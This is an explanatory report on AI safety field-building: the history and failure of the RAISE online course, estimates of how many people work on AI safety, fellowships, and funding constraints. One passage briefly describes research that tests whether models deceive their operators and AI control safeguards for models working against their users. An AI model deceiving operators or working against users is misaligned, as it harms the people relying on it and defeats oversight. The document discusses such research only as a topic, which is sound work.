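# AI safety education as a cause area: recruiting, training and hiring researchers

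## What AI safety education is and why it was called a cause area

AI safety education means finding, teaching, testing and placing people who will do AI safety work. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In June 2019 RAISE, a small project that had spent two years on an online course for would-be researchers, claimed that most AI safety organisations had to think about hiring and training, but "no one is specializing in it". RAISE called AI safety education a cause area, a term from effective altruism, which is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It proposed to fill the gap itself by advising funders, students and employers.

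Education is one part of what people in AI safety call field-building, which is work other than research that helps a field grow or function, such as training, placement and coordination.

### What AI safety researchers do, and who employs them

AI safety work falls roughly into technical and non-technical research. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) classifies any research directly related to AI safety as technical, whether it consists of machine-learning experiments or conceptual work. It classifies governance and policy research as non-technical, along with "meta-level" studies of the field.

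A technical researcher might examine a trained model to find which internal components produce a certain answer (interpretability), or write tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or deceive its operators (evaluations, usually called "evals"). Others design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its users (AI control). A few study the mathematics of goal-directed systems in general. People in non-technical roles draft standards, advise ministries and legislators, forecast how fast AI will develop, or campaign.

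Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all pay for this work. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of its technical total. Nonprofits are mostly small. METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided, had 31 people, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control, had 10. University groups, including those at MIT, Stanford, Cambridge and Peking University, had between 3 and 20 people. Governments started later, but the largest employer of technical staff on the list was the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the largest employer of non-technical staff was the European AI Office, with 50 people each.

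### From first hearing of the problem to supervising others

Recruiters use the word "pipeline" for the stages between first hearing of AI safety and working in it independently. *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a description of the RAISE project from about January 2018, sketched one. A reader would finish a popular essay on superintelligence, follow a link to articles on probability and game theory, and take an online course with self-marking assignments. A recruiter would then read the answers and pick out the promising students. Today's path involves more people.

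Ines hears about the problem from a friend in her university's AI safety group. She joins a cohort course, where a small group discusses assigned readings with a facilitator. By the end she can explain the main risks and lines of research, but she cannot yet run an experiment, so she goes to a bootcamp. In this short, full-time technical course, she learns to train small language models and study their internal workings. Someone with a machine-learning degree might skip the bootcamp, while someone headed for policy would probably look for a government internship instead.

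Ines's next step is supervised research, so she applies for fellowships. These are fixed-term, usually paid placements in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who proposes or supervises the project. Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) formally require neither a PhD nor earlier machine-learning publications. But they run only once or twice a year, with short application periods, and by October 2026 many had already closed their winter cohorts. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes this stage from an applicant's view, as several months of reading faculty and mentor pages, one project after another, mostly without success so far.

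Madeleine L (2026) went to a conference in Oxford to ask researchers how to get into technical AI safety research, and recorded their advice in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*. One adviser said, "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reasoning was that newcomers need to correct mistaken views quickly, and working with others speeds that up.

Ines gets into the fellowship on her second application. Afterwards she looks for a first job, and a nonprofit offers her a work trial, a period of real work, usually paid, that an employer uses to decide whether to hire someone. She gets the job and at first runs experiments that other people have designed. She works independently later, once colleagues trust her research taste, meaning her ability to pick promising questions, scope them and drop bad ones without guidance. Some years later she supervises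 fellows of her own. The pipeline therefore produces its own supervisors, and the number of people who reach this stage limits how many newcomers can do supervised research.

Some people leave this path on purpose. The field also employs generalists, who work in operations, programme management or organisation-building.

### What makes something a cause area

A cause area is a problem that effective altruists treat as a separate target for money and careers. Malaria and factory farming are standard examples. To compare such problems they use three tests. Scale is the amount of good that solving the problem would do. Neglect is how little money and labour already goes into it. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. The three fit together as a product:

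good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more people) × (% more people per extra person)

The factors on the right are scale, tractability and neglect, in that order, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglect is the easiest to work out. One newcomer adds 2% to a field of 50 people and 0.1% to a field of 1,000, so if scale and tractability were equal, that person would do twenty times as much good in the smaller field. They seldom are equal, and tractability is usually the factor that people have to guess.

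80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, that very few people work on these risks compared with climate change or public health, and that progress is possible because humans still choose how to design and deploy AI systems.

Education fits the tests less neatly because it is a means of working on a problem, so its importance depends on that of AI safety as a whole. Its neglect and tractability have to be shown separately. AI safety could be short of people even while many organisations were training them, so education is not necessarily neglected just because the cause is. RAISE's sentence about nobody specialising was a claim that education in particular was neglected.

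### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for treating AI safety education as a cause area of its own runs as follows.

1. The AI safety field lacks people.
2. Lack of training or placement is what holds back those who would join.
3. Additional people would do useful safety work.
4. A specialist body would train and place them better than employers acting alone.

The claims that AI safety was short of people and that training was the obstacle both go back to the launch of the project that became RAISE. In *Announcing AASAA*, Toon Alfrink (2017) called the field "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that it was held back mainly by a shortage of able people. Alfrink had met many intelligent people who were willing to change careers but could not. They had to learn each idea from its original paper, usually with nobody to answer questions, and had no assurance that they would be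 paid for their work afterwards. A reader who asked for evidence of the talent constraint was referred to a statement from November 2015 and invited to offer a correction if things had changed.

These are separate claims, though writers often treat them as one. A field can lack people even when trained candidates are available, because it has too few posts, too little money for salaries or too few senior researchers to supervise anyone new. A better course would then produce better-prepared applicants for the same number of places. Alfrink's account covers part of this, since the missing wage is a problem for placing people as well as for teaching them.

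The claim that additional researchers are useful also needs support. A newcomer may take a post that someone equally good would have filled, or may use up more of a mentor's time than the resulting research is worth. A programme should therefore be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours argues that the problem is neglected, and that with so few people working on it, each additional person can make a bigger difference. RAISE's volunteers reasoned similarly in *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. They thought that their course, if it went well, might double the number of researchers, and they took the value of that to be obvious.

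The premise about a specialist body concerns division of labour. An employer that trains a beginner pays the whole cost and may then lose the person to another employer. It also learns only from its own applicants. A body that served every employer could spread the cost of a course or a test, and could follow people from one stage of the pipeline to the next. But an employer knows what its own jobs demand, which an outside trainer has to find out. RAISE had identified 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of which did not know of each other, and thought coordination was poor enough to favour a specialist body.

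If any of the four premises is false, the argument for treating AI safety education as a separate cause area fails, though there may still be good reasons to run a particular course or fellowship.

### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of the field's size help show both how short of people it is and how neglected the problem is, but they vary a good deal depending on who made them. Alfrink, RAISE and McAleese have published estimates, and 80,000 Hours has published figures more than once. One of its estimates is Benjamin Hilton's, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023). In the table below, a full-time equivalent is one full-time worker or, for example, two people working half time.

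| Date | Estimate | Who counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | about 50 | "researchers", with no stated method | Alfrink |
| About January 2018 | about 100 | "researchers", with no stated method | *Road To AI Safety Excellence* |
| 2022 | about 400 | full-time equivalents: 300 technical, 100 non-technical | McAleese |
| January 2023 | about 400 (90% interval: 200 to 1,000) | people working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe | Hilton |
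| September 2025 | about 1,100 | full-time equivalents: 600 technical, 500 non-technical | McAleese |
| 2026 | "a few thousand" | people focused on the most important risks from AI | 80,000 Hours |

The two early figures probably differ because they define "researcher" differently, not because the field doubled between the middle of 2017 and the start of 2018. Hilton's estimate also leaves out about 800 people in complementary roles, though 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain about that number.

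McAleese's count for 2025 is the most detailed of these. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. His count covers 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, replied that it includes only people at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, and McAleese agreed. It leaves out academics who work on safety full time under some other label. The same critic noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and put the center's own technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10.

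There are errors in the other direction too. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. The technical total also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, where much of the work is training or hosting researchers, so some of the people counted are doing AI safety education.

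McAleese's company figures look low. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese's two lists have 105 people at those four companies, including 25 at OpenAI. Some of the gap must come from definitions, since Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", and some from hiring in the six months between the two counts. Replacing McAleese's figure for these companies with Olson's would raise his total to nearly 1,400.

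McAleese fitted a curve to the technical headcount and estimated growth of 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. This is probably an underestimate, because he gave each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This method gives about 110 technical people in the field in 2017, twice Alfrink's figure, and overcounting the early years lowers the estimated growth rate. His separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that technical staff grew by about 26% a year, although part of that growth comes from a longer list of organisations.

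The figure of 1,100 for the end of 2025 is therefore best read as a low estimate of the number of people the field itself would recognise. 80,000 Hours also thinks it is an undercount, for the same reason as McAleese's critic, and prefers "a few thousand", based on judgement rather than a count. Even a few thousand is roughly the staff size of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people.

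## The first attempt: the RAISE online course, 2017 to 2019

Toon Alfrink, a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, announced a project called Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia (AASAA) on 15 June 2017. He later renamed it Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE). *Announcing AASAA* described two phases. Volunteers would first condense the field into an online course open to anyone. Alfrink would then use the course as a proof of concept to convince universities to teach the subject themselves.

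Alfrink based the university phase on the assumption that most academics meet a subject as students, find it interesting and stay with it for life. He concluded that AI safety was unpopular mainly because few students had come across it, but noted that someone should check the assumption. In the discussion under *Announcing AASAA*, he also conceded that the plan for persuading academics was "still a bit vague" and that he did not know how a new field becomes fashionable.

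By early 2018 the team had postponed this phase. When a reader asked why RAISE didn't simply make it easier for computer science PhD students to work on safety, the team replied that academia is an old bureaucracy with entrenched interests, and that changing it would take too much effort. From then on, RAISE worked almost entirely on the course.

### Why willing people did not become researchers

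Alfrink proposed a remedy for each obstacle he had seen. Clearer explanations than those in the research papers would help students learn the material faster, and studying with others would relieve their isolation and keep them going. For the risk of ending up without a job, he proposed a tested path with milestones to show students their progress, although it could not guarantee them paid work.

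RAISE put most of its labour into the explanations. It listed among its inspirations an essay on "research debt", the work that every new reader has to do because results are badly explained. Suppose that a group of papers takes a newcomer 20 hours to understand, and that a good lesson cuts this to 5. If the lesson takes 300 hours to make, 20 people have to use it before it has saved as much time as it took. A course with hundreds of students can easily reach that number, but it is harder for a lesson on one specialised topic in a field that Alfrink put at about 50 researchers.

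One early commenter agreed that research debt was a huge problem but doubted that dedicated explainers would solve it. The best explanations the commenter knew came from researchers who did some explaining on the side. RAISE instead asked people who were still learning the subject to explain it.

### How volunteers made a lesson

The team started with corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Once the first unit was good enough, they meant to use the same process for every other topic. *Road To AI Safety Excellence* describes it in some detail:

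1. Volunteers in a weekly study group read the papers and wrote summaries. For corrigibility there were about nine papers.
2. From the summaries they drew mind maps, which are diagrams of how the ideas connect, and decided which videos the unit needed.
3. They drafted a script for each video.
4. About once a week, a content developer went through a draft with Robert Miles, who already made YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles changed the script to his liking and filmed it at a lightboard, a glass panel on which a lecturer can write while facing the camera.
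5. At a separate meeting, volunteers used the finished videos to write exercises and tried out one another's. The team added a selection of these to the course.

Each lecture segment was to last three to six minutes, with questions between segments, and a few of the questions would be open problems. A student might learn that one theory of rational choice improves on another but still has known flaws, and then spend at least ten minutes trying to invent a better one. The team's recruiter was to look for talent in the students' answers, so the course would also work as a selection test.

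The work was slow. The study group had 13 members in early 2018, each committed to at least four hours a week. If everyone came, that made 52 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. The first lesson took roughly three months. The team calculated that at that rate it would need about six months to finish corrigibility and more than five years to finish all of AI safety, but it wanted to complete the whole course in two years.

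The team also needed help deciding what to teach. In *Looking for AI Safety Experts to Provide High Level Guidance for RAISE*, a 2018 request, it asked specialists to list the sections for each part of the course and the papers to base them on. Knowing that specialists had little time, it promised to ask for nothing more. The volunteers had already summarised their first nine papers while the team was still looking for this guidance.

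### What the team finished

RAISE produced parts of four separate tracks.

| Track | Material it started from | What students could use by mid-2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | about nine research papers | a pilot lesson |
| Mathematics prerequisites | textbooks, and a study plan from 2015 | a 20-level reading plan, with 13 levels online |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | research papers | eight lessons |
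| Iterated distillation and amplification | a series of online essays by Paul Christiano | a series in 14 parts |

Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built the prerequisites track and abandoned it in 2015, and in the spring of 2018 they agreed to revive it with RAISE. Each module assigned students chapters from existing textbooks and a few exercises to check their understanding. *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* announced the first module, on basic logic, for 4 May 2018, with another every Friday. The team hoped that a fifth of the material in a bachelor's degree would teach four fifths of the relevant concepts. It soon slowed to one module every two weeks because it could not prepare them properly in less time.

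The track began with truth tables and set theory, moved on to Turing machines (a simple mathematical model of a computer), and ended with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what a formal system can prove. The team had also promised probability and planned to add machine learning later, but the version it released in July 2019 included neither.

The two research tracks came out in the spring of 2019. *RAISE is launching their MVP* explained that February that the team would publish a lesson on inverse reinforcement learning every Monday and a batch on iterated distillation and amplification every Thursday. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of something that people can try.) Students were told to set aside a full day a week for each track.

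Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a score for each outcome, and the system learns which behaviour earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes the behaviour and infers the reward. The first lesson covered the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks past a bakery every morning may dislike bread or may be late for work. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes every action equally good. Later lessons covered ways of narrowing the choice, such as watching the person in several situations or asking questions. RAISE published the eight lessons between 4 March and 22 April, taking seven weeks instead of the ten or so it had allowed.

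Iterated distillation and amplification is Christiano's proposal for training capable systems in small steps. A person works on a hard task with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they do better than the person or the assistant could alone. The developers then train a new assistant to imitate the group's answers, give the person copies of it, and repeat the process. RAISE took Christiano's own essays, moved them to its teaching platform and added exercises. This required much less writing than the other research track.

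### People and money

More than 80 people signed up to volunteer, but Alfrink could not get most of them to show up consistently. The team had to introduce new volunteers to the work, and it could not plan far ahead because it never knew who would attend. It gradually began to pay people instead.

RAISE had little money. A public appeal in 2018 asked for $30,000 to cover the coming year, but a month or two later the team had received only about $10,000. According to Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), the income supported about one full-time worker on a low wage, and the project never had more than two months' funding in hand. Alfrink spent nearly all his time keeping the project running, which left him no time to review much of the material that others were writing.

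About a year into the project, the team moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave free accommodation to people working on effective altruist projects. RAISE could now afford about four full-time workers, and output rose quickly. The team produced the eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning and the series on amplification during this period. Alfrink came to think that relying on volunteers had been a mistake, at least for this kind of work. The rise in output supports that view, but the move changed several things at once: people now had contracts or free lodging, lived in the same building and worked full time.

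### The April 2019 trial

RAISE tested its course in April 2019 and did not get a positive result. The team blamed the design of the test. There were few participants and their scores varied widely, which could have hidden any effect. The team also had not tested participants before the lessons. It later thought it clearly should have, but the funder's one-month deadline had made testing both before and after almost impossible.

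An invented example shows how little such a trial can reveal. Suppose that 10 people take the course, 10 similar people do not, and all 20 then sit the same test, marked out of 100. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that about two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. Chance alone will then make the two group averages differ. The usual size of that difference, called the standard error, is

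15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 6.7 points.

Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With two groups of 10, the gap between them has to be about 2.1 standard errors, or 14 points. A course that raised scores by 7 points, which most teachers would be pleased with, would produce a significant result only about one time in six. Even if the true effect were 14 points, the result would not be significant about half the time.

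Testing people beforehand helps because much of the variation in scores comes from what they already know. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, comparing each person's improvement reduces the smallest detectable gap between the groups from 14 points to about 9. More participants would also help, but without the earlier test, detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 70 people in each group.

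The failed trial is therefore only very weak evidence that the course did not work, and no evidence that it did. RAISE did learn from the trial that it hardly knew how much anyone was using the lessons, because its software was not yet mature enough to record this. The same limitation would have made it hard to carry out the plan to find future researchers by reading students' answers.

### Two funders say no

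Chris Leong, who had stayed at the EA Hotel, believed that the trial had ended the project. Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* does not mention the trial. Alfrink wrote that before the launch, the best way to get money had seemed to be to finish the product and let funders judge it. After the launch, rejections were harder to explain away, and RAISE received two. A major AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, stopped its experimental funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund for work on the long-run future, turned down an application.

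Alfrink then asked what version of RAISE they would pay for. They replied, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the aim but that the course wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. He received a tentative offer of a personal grant to step back and think about what AI safety needed, but declined it for career reasons. The team's plan to become consultants instead, published in June 2019, was heavily criticized, and they shut everything down soon afterwards. Alfrink had run out of money and was tired. He also thought the project was less important than he once had, partly because an insider had told him that the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers.

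The Long-Term Future Fund was willing to support teaching. It gave Robert Miles, the lecturer in RAISE's videos, $39,000 to continue making videos about AI alignment. Miles had an audience and a record of explaining the subject well, and he could continue without a curriculum or a team of volunteers.

Most of the lessons in *RAISE post-mortem* concern how Alfrink started. He had 10 to 15 hours a week, no dedicated co-founder, no contact with funders and little technical knowledge of AI safety, and he called the attempt "downright quixotic". He advised his former self to build up a network, some expertise and some savings first, and to have a funding plan that would let him work for long periods without worrying about money. He should also have gone to established researchers sooner. One of them had told him that an hour spent on advice was worthwhile if it changed what someone did with their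 next hundred hours.

When a reader asked why the project had felt like a good idea, Alfrink replied that he had been naive about the work involved in making an online course. As a student assistant, he had seen a professor plan an entire course the day before it began, though that course already had a syllabus and a settled subject. He had also visited Berkeley, where people were sharing a prediction that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was only 15 years away. And the project had started small, and each step towards something bigger had seemed logical when he took it.

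### Criticism of the team and the syllabus

In September 2019, Leong asked in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* what had worried people about the project's goal, apart from its failure to reach it. Several answers were about the team. Oliver Habryka, who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that its members had no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background they were trying to teach, and that they therefore taught the obvious things rather than the useful ones. Habryka still thought the project had promise and added that few people had the skills to carry it out. Larks, who wrote under a pseudonym, checked old notes and reported a similar impression that the team was inexperienced for something so difficult and that its timetable was poorly calibrated.

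RAISE's own documents support much of this. *Road To AI Safety Excellence* listed five people with full responsibility for the project, a role that required only a "superficial" technical understanding. The content developer, who was to check the quality of everything, needed a near-complete understanding, but the post was empty in early 2018. Davide Zagami filled it a year later. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2* (2019) describes Zagami as a computer engineering graduate teaching himself alignment research. Hoagy Cunningham, who adapted Christiano's essays, had a degree in politics, philosophy and economics and was studying mathematics and computer science on his own. Both could explain what they had just learned, which recent learners sometimes do well, but neither was in a position to judge which parts of the field would still matter in a few years.

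Habryka's charge fits the prerequisites track less well. One of its creators had done academic research in the foundations of mathematics and knew the material well, but this background determined the syllabus. In the discussion under *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong*, the creator wrote that the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of goal-directed systems, had been "a more natural starting point" for someone with that training. Logic and computability theory are useful for MIRI's kind of research but of little use to someone who wants to run experiments on trained models, as the team acknowledged when it released the full reading plan.

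One argument for the choice was that machine learning already had plenty of good courses, while people interested in MIRI's work had little to help them learn it, especially after leaving university. The team also reported that the leading safety researchers who saw the track had all liked it.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, was not convinced. Shah supported making it easier for newcomers to catch up, and said that much of the newsletter's value came from doing so. But mathematics courses already existed, and Shah distinguished mathematical knowledge from mathematical thinking. Mathematical thinking includes being able to prove Pythagoras' theorem from first principles, rather than just knowing it, and working out that one extreme value shifts an average more than a median. Shah thought this kind of thinking was extremely useful to a safety researcher but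 most mathematical knowledge was not, probably even at MIRI.

The exercises in the track asked students to prove things, so it also trained some of the thinking, but nobody needed RAISE for that. Newcomers had nowhere else to learn how to use the mathematics on a safety problem, or how to tell which question to ask. A commenter had pointed this out in 2018, before the first module appeared. Peter McCluskey, replying to Leong, doubted that any course could teach this. McCluskey expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who asked questions nobody had thought of, and the skills for that are hard to teach.

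### What Alfrink thought in 2021

In November 2021, Alfrink added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* about why a new Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed. He concluded that the main reason was that its organisers used existing readings, which left them free to concentrate on running the course. He was surprised that this mattered more than their having more money, more time and more senior staff. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of doing the same.

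MIRI, 80,000 Hours and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had all published reading lists by 2017, the year Alfrink began. Two of RAISE's four tracks used other people's writing. The prerequisites modules pointed to textbooks, and the amplification series came from Christiano. Neither track required the long process of producing summaries, mind maps and scripts.

But students on either track still worked alone. Alfrink had named loneliness as an obstacle in 2017, and RAISE wrote on its project page that the company of people with the same goal mattered more for motivation than anything else. RAISE planned to provide that company by keeping a list of local study groups and helping people to host them. The Cambridge course put people in groups of four to six, and *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* had each group meet a facilitator for an hour and a half a week. The Cambridge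 course was much cheaper to make because it used existing readings. If its students were also more likely to keep going, the weekly meetings are probably a large part of the reason.

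## Why no organisation had specialised by 2019

RAISE was roughly right in June 2019 that nobody specialised in hiring and training for AI safety. Several organisations recruited and taught newcomers, some on a fair scale, but each handled only part of the pipeline, worked mostly for one employer, or divided its effort among several causes.

### What already existed

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that taught people to reason better, came closest to specialising. Every summer from 2015, it and MIRI ran a free residential programme for people with a background in mathematics or computing. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) describes the second programme as two weeks of help for new researchers who wanted to contribute to MIRI's own agenda. By 2019, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, the fellows also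 studied the main disagreements among the field's leaders and spent several days on open problems with MIRI's staff.

In 2018 CFAR and MIRI added a workshop of four or five days for programmers. On its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page, MIRI offered to pay for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. The two organisations held it six to nine times a year, for about 15 people at a time. That makes 90 to 135 people a year, about as many as RAISE thought worked in the whole field.

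The workshops seem to have been better at selecting people than at training them. Arthur, who wrote *AIRCS Workshop*, attended one while applying for a job at MIRI. A MIRI staff member said they had doubted beforehand whether he knew enough about AI safety, and that the workshop confirmed the doubt. MIRI turned him down but hoped he would keep in touch. He presumably needed some months of study, more than a five-day workshop could provide.

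According to *CFAR progress report and future plans* (2019), CFAR planned to continue recruiting and training alignment researchers in 2020, mainly for MIRI, and to keep giving other organisations some help with recruitment. So an organisation with experience of this work already existed, but it had much less to offer someone who wanted to work on policy.

AI Safety Camp, which a group of students and early-career researchers started in 2018, covered more subjects, including policy. Small teams worked on a research question online and then met to finish it. *What is the AI Safety Camp?* lists seven weeks online and ten days together for the second camp, in Prague. For the first camp, the organisers had booked a flat for 12 people, but received 32 applications, most of them good, and hired a whole hostel instead. Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and left the second camp to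 others. The camp's organisers expected courses such as RAISE's to teach people the basics first, and they had no jobs to offer at the end.

Research centres offered internships to people who were further along. Applicants for the *CHCAI/MIRI research internship in AI safety*, run by the Center for Human-Compatible AI and MIRI, had to send a one- or two-page proposal setting out a problem they could make progress on in a summer. The proposal also had to match a research agenda or a particular adviser's interests. The people Alfrink had met in 2017, who were still struggling through the papers, could not have written such a proposal.

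80,000 Hours worked on placement for several causes, including AI. In 2018 it advised 217 people individually, ran a job board and had one employee who spent most of his time headhunting, enough to serve a couple of organisations thoroughly. In early 2020 it wrote in *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide* that it could speak to only about a fifth of the people who applied for advice. It had about 14 staff for six priority areas, or 2.3 for each, and it invited other groups to fill the gaps.

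80,000 Hours published its reasons for not doing more. For the rest of the field, one has to infer the explanation from complaints made at the time and from later events.

### A small field with busy experts

A specialist organisation would have had few posts to fill. If the field had 100 researchers in 2018 and was growing by 26% a year, the rate that McAleese's counts imply for 2022 to 2025, it would have needed about 26 new people a year, or fewer than one for each of the 30 organisations that RAISE had identified. An employer that hires so rarely has little reason to pay someone else to recruit for it.

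This is an inference, and there is evidence against it. Many more people wanted training than could get it. 80,000 Hours had 3,800 sign-ups to its waiting list for advice in 2018, though not all of them were interested in AI. It also believed more organisations deserved a headhunter than it could serve. A specialist could have started small, as AI Safety Camp's third session received a grant of only $25,000. The size of the field limited how large a specialist could grow, but probably didn't rule one out.

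The shortage of expert time is better documented. In their application for that $25,000, the camp's organisers wrote that established researchers did not have time to supervise many students. The founders had therefore designed the camp so that an adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the choice of project, and about as long on the drafts. Their enquiries suggested that researchers would probably agree to this, but that a continuing commitment would be harder to get.

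MIRI's researchers spent days at a time with newcomers at the summer programme and the workshops, probably because MIRI could hire the best of them. Employers that expected to lose the people they trained had less reason to spend that time, which is a good argument for an organisation that specialised in training. But that organisation would have had to find its teachers among the same few researchers.

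People with enough standing to run a specialist body were generally busy with research. Those who offered to run one mostly came from outside that group and had trouble winning trust. When RAISE proposed to become a consultancy, a funder objected that this was almost the opposite of what they had advised Alfrink to do, which was to work out what had to happen for AI to go well. In the funder's view, RAISE was proposing to tell other people what to do before it understood the problem itself. The funder also quoted a warning that each failed attempt to rally people around a new solution makes the next attempt harder.

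### No agreed syllabus

Researchers also disagreed about which problems mattered, so it was hard to decide what a newcomer should learn. In the discussion under *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, the RAISE team said it had not chosen a subject to follow corrigibility and expected to have a better idea once it had started.

Even a funder could disagree with the research it was paying for. In March 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a PhD student who worked on impact measures, which are ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. In the fund's *April 2019* report, Oliver Habryka recommended the grant but thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He liked the way Turner worked, and relied on other researchers who were excited about impact measures. Habryka and those researchers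 would have disagreed about whether to include the subject in a syllabus.

A course can still teach people about a disagreement, as the summer fellows programme did in 2019 when it asked participants to learn why different open questions seem more pressing under different assumptions. The lack of consensus was a bigger obstacle to writing an examination that every employer would accept. Such an examination would have been very useful to a body that placed people across the field, but nobody seems to have tried to write one.

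### Funders with little time to judge newcomers

Alfrink thought new organisations in effective altruism went unfunded because funders had too few people to assess them. He published *EA is vetting-constrained* in March 2019 under the name "EA person" because criticising potential funders might endanger projects he was associated with. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) lists the essay under Alfrink's name, alongside rival explanations such as a shortage of specific skills and a general aversion to risk.

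The essay started from the puzzle of why many able people could not find work in effective altruism when its donors had billions of dollars. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ these people, and he knew five of the founders. Funders may have thought the organisations were not good enough, or they may have had too few staff to assess them and so made the safer choice of funding groups they already knew. Alfrink expected that both explanations were partly true.

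Alfrink's evidence was mainly two cases. In the first, a funder turned down a new project that had reached the interview stage, saying that it lacked the expertise to judge such work and relied heavily on references. In the second, a new project approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which put off its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and still had not replied. Alfrink also pointed out that the main effective altruist funds mostly gave money to established organisations. A reader answered that this was true of the August 2018 grants Alfrink had linked to, but that the next two rounds had included less established projects.

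Several grantmakers replied, and they disagreed with one another. A manager of a fund for projects that support effective altruism itself said there had been plenty of time to assess applications, because so few arrived. The fund had paid for about a quarter of them, about half were clearly not good enough, and the rest were borderline. The manager thought projects lacked mentoring and someone to seek them out. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, thought Alfrink was pointing in roughly the right direction. The easy grants had already been made, and each new one took more work, such as advising an inexperienced team or persuading it to change its plans. Another commenter, who was working on a system for giving feedback on proposals, thought hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect, because they would still have to consult senior experts about AI alignment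 projects, and those experts were few and busy.

One reader doubted this last point, noting that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and judge a company largely by its founders. But that method works badly for unknown founders, the people Alfrink was worried about.

The Long-Term Future Fund's March 2019 grants, which gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, are better evidence than the anecdotes because the fund published its reasoning. It relied partly on recommendations from trusted people, which several of the explanations mention. Habryka felt least sure about a $10,000 grant for self-study before a PhD, and wrote that with even slightly more time the next step would have been to talk to the applicant. Yet Habryka recommended the AI Safety Camp grant without knowing any of the organisers well, because participants had given good reports. Applicants without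 connections could therefore get money if there was other evidence to judge them by.

RAISE itself is a poor example of the vetting problem, because the fund did examine it and was sceptical of the product. Alfrink had a stronger complaint about how little applicants learned from a refusal. In a 2021 comment he described a later application, which he had given a 20% chance of success, and calculated that he had learned about 0.3 bits from its rejection. The information in an event of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a refusal he had thought 80% likely carried log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits, about a third of what one learns from a coin toss. He proposed that funders make small first grants quickly, talk to the recipient after each period and stop paying once they lose confidence. One of RAISE's last funders had done almost exactly this, with an hour's conversation each month, and this finally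 persuaded Alfrink to quit.

### Slow results

Training also takes a long time to produce results that a funder can count. 80,000 Hours estimated that career advice took three years to have its full effect. In 2018 it recorded ten of the larger career changes it aimed for, as many as from 2011 to 2017 combined, but it also downgraded seven smaller ones that it had counted in earlier years. Judging it on a single year could therefore have been misleading.

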